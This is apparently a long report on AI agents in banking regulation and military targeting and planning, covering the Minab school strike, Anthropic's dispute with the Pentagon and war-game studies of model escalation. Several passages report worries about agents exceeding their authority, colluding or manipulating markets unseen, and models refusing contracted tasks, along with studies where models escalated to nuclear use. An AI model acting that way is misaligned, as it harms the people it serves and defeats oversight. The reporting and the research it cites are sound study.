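Two experiments from 2025 tested language models as traders. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira put language-model agents in a simulated stock market, where they followed the strategies set by their prompts. The market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could make many agents act alike. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee used language models in place of people to repeat laboratory studies of herding, in which traders copy each other and ignore their own information. The models herded less than people had, but they could be led to herd when it was the best strategy and the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit.

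Traders can move together without copying each other if they make the same mistake. The 2026 survey points out that a market can set accurate prices even when each trader is naive, provided that their errors are independent. If 100 traders misjudge a share's value by a typical $10 each, their average is off by only about $1, because most of the errors cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about $7, and adding more traders hardly reduces the error. Agents that run on the same model could easily have correlated errors. Even agents on many different models shared a strong preference for the first offer in the simulated shopping market that Microsoft's researchers built.

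### Validating an agent without a fixed task

Banks have long had to manage "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on a faulty model. They have a well-established way to validate a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They state its purpose, test it on past loans and later compare its predictions with actual defaults. An agent meant to fix stuck payments is much harder to validate. It may search records in one case and write to another bank in the next, so the bank has no single prediction to compare with an outcome.

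On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still emphasises a model's purpose. It recommends that a bank normally validate a model before first using it, have independent experts challenge it, and do further analysis before extending it to a new use. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own policies.

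The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A system like Goldman's might therefore fall outside it for two reasons, because its language model is generative AI and its rules may not count as a model. The gap has limited practical effect, since the guidance is voluntary and mainly intended for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, regulators were questioning banks privately, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

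The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order requires. Under the framework, an agent's risk depends mainly on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, and less on how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

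The most useful advice for open-ended agents concerns permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might document before deployment: what the agent is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. A payment agent, for example, could have permission to read instructions and propose corrections, but not to release money. The bank couldn't predict the agent's every step, but it could test whether the agent ever exceeds those limits. The framework also suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance.

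The framework sets no requirements for banks, and Morrison Foerster's summary lists many things a bank "may" do. Because of risks from AI, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own examination guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

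| Document | Intended for | Treatment of AI agents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Banks, mainly large ones | Excluded | Voluntary |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Bank examiners | Covered | Sets no requirements for banks |
| FINRA oversight report, December 2025 | Brokerage firms | Lists their risks | Adds no new rules |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines, November 2025 | All financial institutions | Covered | Not legally binding |

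The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body with legal powers, oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its 2026 report was the first to treat agents as a separate topic. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct what happened. For generative AI in general, it describes logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people check for errors (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The version record would show whether a supplier had updated the model since the firm tested it. In its 2027 report, FINRA returned to agents and asked firms to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

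The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a single set of guidelines for all kinds of AI, including agents, which avoids the gap between models and agents in the American approach. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would face stricter controls.

Testing at each firm can't reveal whether many firms' agents would make the same mistake. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar models or data could take increasingly similar positions, then all sell at once in a crisis and drive prices down further. It also considered whether autonomous models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes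 (2026) that concern has since spread among banking regulators (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

Under the US guidance, banks should consider risks that several models share, but a bank can examine only its own models. To find errors common to the whole market, a supervisor would have to know which firms rely on which models, or run many firms' agents through the same simulated crisis and see how many try to sell.

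## Defence: Maven and the choice of targets in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that helps the US military choose what to strike. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, and its AI models pick out objects and propose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike that morning killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

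Like Genie, the system that analyses outage requests for California's grid operator, Maven prepares material for people who then decide. The main risk with Genie is that nobody flags a dangerous outage. Maven can also do harm by proposing a place that should never be a target, if reviewers accept the proposal.

### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles and people in drone video faster than analysts could. Google worked on it at first but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which does much more than recognise images.

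US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an Iranian missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse. The wartime details are secret, but 2024 accounts by Bloomberg and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggest the work is divided roughly as follows.

1. **Find.** A satellite photographs the area, and an image-recognition model marks one of the shapes as a probable launcher.
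2. **Fix.** Analysts establish the exact position and compare the image with other evidence, such as intercepted radio messages. Maven puts this evidence on the same map.
3. **Track.** Drones or satellites follow the launcher if it moves, and Maven updates its position.
4. **Target.** Staff decide whether the launcher is a lawful target, estimate the danger to civilians and choose a weapon. Maven can rank the candidates, suggest which aircraft or missile could reach each one, and help to draft the target package, a file with the coordinates and the evidence. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
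5. **Engage.** A crew fires the weapon. Maven can pass the order to the crew but does not launch anything.
6. **Assess.** Analysts use new images to judge what the strike hit.

The military may start to assess a building as a target years before a war. It keeps lists of possible targets with a record for each, and choosing the right target depends on that record still being correct. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was several years old, and planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

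Maven's image-recognition models may mistake a lorry for a launcher. Testers can measure how often such errors occur by giving the models pictures whose contents are known. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Newer models are probably better, but even a perfect one would recognise only what is visible. It could identify a building but might not show who uses it.

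A language model can summarise hundreds of reports on a site or answer an analyst's questions about them, but it may leave out the one report that matters. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's model Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. At least one other language model was in use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a June court filing in which the administration acknowledged that AI from Elon Musk's company had helped enable strikes.

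Maven is only loosely agentic. Most of its known functions display, sort or suggest, which would hardly pass Inria's test. A language model could make it more agentic by deciding which databases to search, requesting new images and assembling the target package without instructions for each step. Claude can act as an agent when it has access to tools, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It is not publicly known whether the military used Claude this way against Iran. If it did, and a commander approved each target, Maven would be at level 4 on the five-level scale of autonomy.

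### How much time each decision gets

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This does not mean that each decision took 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at the same time. The average depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they work and how many of them check each target:

minutes per check = (reviewers × hours worked × 60) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

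The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war is not public. The table assumes that everyone works a 12-hour shift, does nothing else during it and reviews only that day's 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | One person checks each target | Three people check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 500 | 6 hours | 2 hours |

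Twenty is a plausible low estimate of the number of targeting staff. In a 2024 study for the Georgetown centre, Emelia Probasco reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A war on this scale probably involved more staff than the exercises.

Two other assumptions matter as much as the number of staff. The table counts only the targets that forces struck, so if reviewers rejected one candidate for each one they approved, every figure in the table would halve. Reviewers could also have checked many of the opening day's targets in advance. With two weeks to prepare, 20 people would have had more than three hours for each of the 1,000 targets, so the pace of the strikes alone can't show that the reviews were hasty.

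The first day was also exceptional. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets, or about 430 a day. At that rate, 20 reviewers working alone would have about 33 minutes per target. But after the opening strikes, a growing share of the targets would have been new, with less time to prepare them.

Maven can produce proposals much faster than any of these staffs could check them. A doc.surf encyclopedia article on the attack puts Maven's capacity at 1,000 target packages an hour. To keep up, 20 reviewers would each have to finish a package every 72 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". Commanders can give them more time by adding reviewers or approving fewer targets, but either choice gives up some of the labour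 or time the software is meant to save.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, sets out the sequence of failures that officials described to Bloomberg. Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still classed the site as military.

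US Central Command, which ran the operation, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a later CNN report that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

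The missiles hit the school between 10:23 and 10:45 a.m. According to doc.surf, the school had decided to close at about 10:00 because of the attacks, but many parents could not get there in time. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy fires from ships, and describes three strikes. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles.

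O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Airwars puts it at no fewer than 157 people. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

The missiles struck soon after the war began and flew to coordinates that staff had prepared, so the site was almost certainly on the list in advance. The problem was therefore that commanders had already decided to go ahead without the checks that the software prompted, rather than that reviewers had only 86 seconds, or even 14 minutes, on the day. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and had been online for years, so a brief search might have been enough to identify it.

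Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation, a US official told Michigan Public (2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released it.

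### What part AI played

Most of what is known about the investigation therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Their accounts agree about the outdated record, which several outlets reported independently within weeks, but are less clear about AI's role. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. By September, the officials whose accounts Chennamkulath summarises named heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines among the causes.

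Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Both accounts could be true if the database classed the school as part of a military base. A program that ranked military sites could then have worked as designed and still put the school on the list. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended.

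That would mean the software did not malfunction, but its design could still have been inadequate. An old record looks more convincing when it appears as a ranked recommendation on a modern map, next to fresh images. Automation bias would then make a reviewer less likely to ask how old the record is. The design also let commanders dismiss the alerts and proceed. Knight Capital's staff likewise overlooked warnings before the firm's trading losses, which an automatic limit would have contained. A similar limit in a targeting system would block approval of any target with an expired record until someone had verified it again.

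Claude's role is even less certain. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. His uncertainty is plausible because the California court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. The military version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Any record of what people asked Claude about the school would have to come from the government or its contractors.

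The military also says that people make the final decisions, according to a headline in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. But a person's approval would not show how much they relied on Maven. To judge that, investigators would need to know what the reviewer saw, how long they looked at it, whether they opened the underlying images and how often they rejected Maven's other proposals.

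### The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets stricter rules for weapons that select their own targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human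 in the loop for every attack.

A system that only recommends targets can fall outside this review because it is not a weapon. People supplied the coordinates for the Tomahawks at Minab, so the missiles did not select their own targets. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven and the missile as one system, a person's approval would probably make the combined system semi-autonomous.

The senior review would apply if a commander let Maven send every launcher it identified with 95% confidence straight to a missile battery, because the combined system would then select and attack targets by itself. But the difference between a system that recommends and one that attacks could be very small in practice. A reviewer who approves every package after a few seconds has formally selected each target, although the same strikes would have happened without the reviewer. The directive sets no minimum time for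 a decision, and it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open so that commanders can adapt it to the weapon and the situation.

This flexibility exists because no fixed number of minutes would suit both a crew defending a ship, who may have seconds, and planners choosing buildings, who may have months. But it also means the most detailed American rule on autonomy puts few limits on the software that prepared thousands of targets in Iran. The laws of war still apply to every strike, however the software is classified. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) regarded the school strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

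### The case for speed and the duty to verify

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The argument for speed is strongest when targets move. A launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. If approval takes half an hour, the missile lands on an empty road and the launcher may attack again. Striking sooner can save lives on the attacker's side, and may save civilians in the cities the launcher would have hit. In principle, sorting intelligence faster could also give staff more time to examine difficult cases.

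Speed had much less value at Minab, however, because the school would still have been in the same place a day later. Feldstein also doubts that the military uses the time it saves for closer checks. He told O'Connor that forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The high number of targets did not bring the result the administration had announced, though speed may still have helped, since the war might have gone worse with fewer strikes.

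Humanitarian law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Critics' main objection under this law is that a process built to approve hundreds of targets a day makes this duty impossible to perform properly. More targets also mean more errors, even when errors are rare. If only one record in 1,000 were wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 such mistakes.

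Defenders of the systems can reply that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time available, and that the law judges commanders on the information they could reasonably have had. People also killed civilians by mistake before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. A fair test would compare Maven's errors with those of human staff on similar targets.

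If the press reports are right, the defence based on feasibility looks weak at Minab, because the images were available, some analysts had noticed the change, and the software had flagged the need for another check. A United Nations mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. No court has ruled on this, and the unpublished investigation could show that particular commanders knew less than the reports imply.

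The time needed for another check depends on how many records were out of date. Suppose each alert took an analyst two hours to verify. If 50 of the first 1,000 targets had triggered an alert, 20 analysts could have checked them in five hours. If 500 had, the same team would have needed 50 hours, or more than four 12-hour shifts. A delay of that length could matter if secrecy depended on a particular date, but the military had been developing possible targets in Iran for years and could have updated the records before it chose the date.

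Lewis argues that AI could help prevent civilian harm, but that militaries rarely ask for features designed to do so and therefore don't get them. A program could compare every target with school directories, hospital lists and recent images, and flag conflicts for a person to resolve. He also wants forces to assess the effects of AI-assisted operations afterwards, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tools make things better or worse. Both proposals would be easier to carry out at Maven's pace than requiring people to reread every file.

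### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

While the Pentagon was using Maven to prepare for the war, it was also arguing with Anthropic about what the military could do with Claude. According to the California court's order, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for work it did not allow ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

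In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

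Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He described Anthropic's concerns as understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the war began on 28 February.

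Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical and within 180 days, which would have been 2 September. The Pentagon could therefore use Claude during the first part of the war, although it had officially declared the model a danger to its own systems.

The Pentagon's supporters object to a private company having a say in military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that places conditions on a technology can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon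 has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect, but the Pentagon would still have had to accept that a supplier could impose them.

"Lawful" is a weak limit, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons in general and the Pentagon can change or waive its own Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's restrictions were also weak. The California court found that they existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical means to enforce them. A ban on autonomous warfare might not cover a system like Maven, in which a person approves each target, so the strike on Minab could have happened under either side's preferred terms.

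Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it, and the courts reached different results.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| What it reviewed | One designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic | The other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains |
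| Main reason | The government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably judged that Claude posed a risk |
| Effect | Blocks the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

The courts also assessed the risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the government has installed it, and that officials had threatened to treat the company as essential days before calling it a danger. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations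 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A supplier without access can't switch off an installed model, so the fear applies mainly to what the supplier builds into each version before delivery. The same concern would apply to any supplier of a model whose workings the military can't inspect, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than other such models.

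On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

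## Defence: agents in planning, war games and drone command

Military staffs also use AI agents to plan operations. Thunderforge, a US project that began in 2025, uses agents to help draft and simulate plans. Officers can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it, so they have more opportunity to catch mistakes than they did with the Maven targeting system in Iran. But plans affect how far a country escalates in a crisis, and language models have often escalated in simulated crises.

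### What a planning staff produces

Suppose an American commander has to move 4,000 soldiers to an allied island within ten days while a hostile fleet patrols nearby. Agents can help with each step of the staff's work.

| Step | What the staff produce | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | A statement of the task, facts, assumptions and limits | Read orders and intelligence reports, then draft the statement |
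| Courses of action | Different ways to do the job, such as going by sea or by air | Propose options and estimate the ships, aircraft and fuel for each |
| War-gaming | An account of how the enemy might respond to each option | Build and run simulations, or play the enemy |
| Comparison | Scores for each option on speed, risk and cost | Fill in the scores and explain them |
| Decision and orders | The commander's choice, then a detailed plan | Draft the plan after the commander has chosen |

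The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Anduril and Microsoft would help and the work would start at the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use* reported that the aim was to let forces plan and adapt "at machine speed".

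By October 2026 both commands had the agents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises other outlets' coverage. Agents can build simulations in hours that used to take specialists weeks to code. In a test by a defence research organisation, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and their work was at least as good.

The result is encouraging, but the published summaries do not name the organisation or give the number of planners. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a handbook, also overstates the result by applying it to planning as a whole, when mission analysis is only one step. If that step takes 10 days of a 40-day planning effort, cutting its time by 36% saves 3.6 days, or 9% of the total.

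The Pentagon is nevertheless spending heavily. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised a contract with Scale AI for data analysis and decision support from $100 million to $500 million in May. Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) reports that technical experts built dozens of prototype apps during the Iran war, working alongside staff at the command that moves American troops and supplies.

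As with Maven's target packages, software can produce options much faster than officers can check them. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action. After an Air Force experiment that year, Major General Robert Claude said that software had written ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the software's options were unworkable. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 100 minutes, and the time saved in writing them hardly matters.

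### Language models in simulated crises

An agent playing a country in a war game must choose when to threaten, attack or back down. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform war games in the coming years.

The best-known early experiment was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, a single language model ran eight countries, which chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human feedback,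 escalated most.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment with newer models, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The crises included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike.

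On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move learned that the change was accidental.

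In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes short of all-out war. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Each model played 14 sides, and the table shows the share of those sides that reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
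|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it also includes sides that only threatened an all-out attack. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had turned a lesser action into a full attack.

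GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of eight with a time limit. In one, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a wide nuclear campaign just before time ran out. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an all-out attack. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a test without time pressure could misrepresent how a model behaves in a crisis.

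No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions. Threats rarely worked, and the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

### Whether games predict advice

Commanders would use a model as an adviser, so its behaviour when running a country in a game may be a poor guide to how it would behave in practice. The rules of Payne's game also rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that refused to concede may simply have been playing to win.

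The framing of a request also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in a board game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly warns that an abstract simulation may leave less room for moral judgement than a realistic one.

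*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the advice models give. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

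In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 had escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its war games. The scenarios and rules differed, but the gap supports the objection that war games exaggerate the danger.

The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8–22% of their answers. Their advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts, who might disagree as much.

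Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and pressure affected its advice as well as its play. It recommended nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. The shift was in the same direction as in Payne's games but far smaller.

How agents behave in games also matters directly if planners use them to play the enemy. In the island example, an enemy agent that never concedes would make a plan based on deterrence look hopeless, and could lead the staff to favour a larger attack than they need.

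Better instructions might reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. But the score did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country could have done very well by surrendering everything.

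The harm from bad advice depends on whether officers follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries on a hypothetical target-identification task. It found some evidence that the cadets were better at judging when to rely on AI. This may not hold for officers assessing a ten-day plan, because a bad plan is harder to recognise than a wrong identification and cadets have little experience of command.

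### Why testing each agent is not enough

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The goal is to provide new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can support such a promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

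Engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then check how they fit together. This works when a specification fixes what one part sends to the next. But agents often send each other ordinary prose, written afresh each time, so nobody can list the messages in advance.

Suppose three agents plan the move to the island. A supply agent schedules the ships to unload on day 8, an air strike agent produces a plan based on soldiers being ashore by day 6, and a surveillance agent sends its drones home on day 7. Each plan is sound on its own assumptions and could pass its own test. If all three were carried out, the ships would unload without surveillance, and the strikes would happen before the soldiers they were meant to support had arrived. Human staffs make such mistakes too, but they may notice the conflict when they talk to each other. Those conversations don't happen when an orchestrator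 merges the plans.

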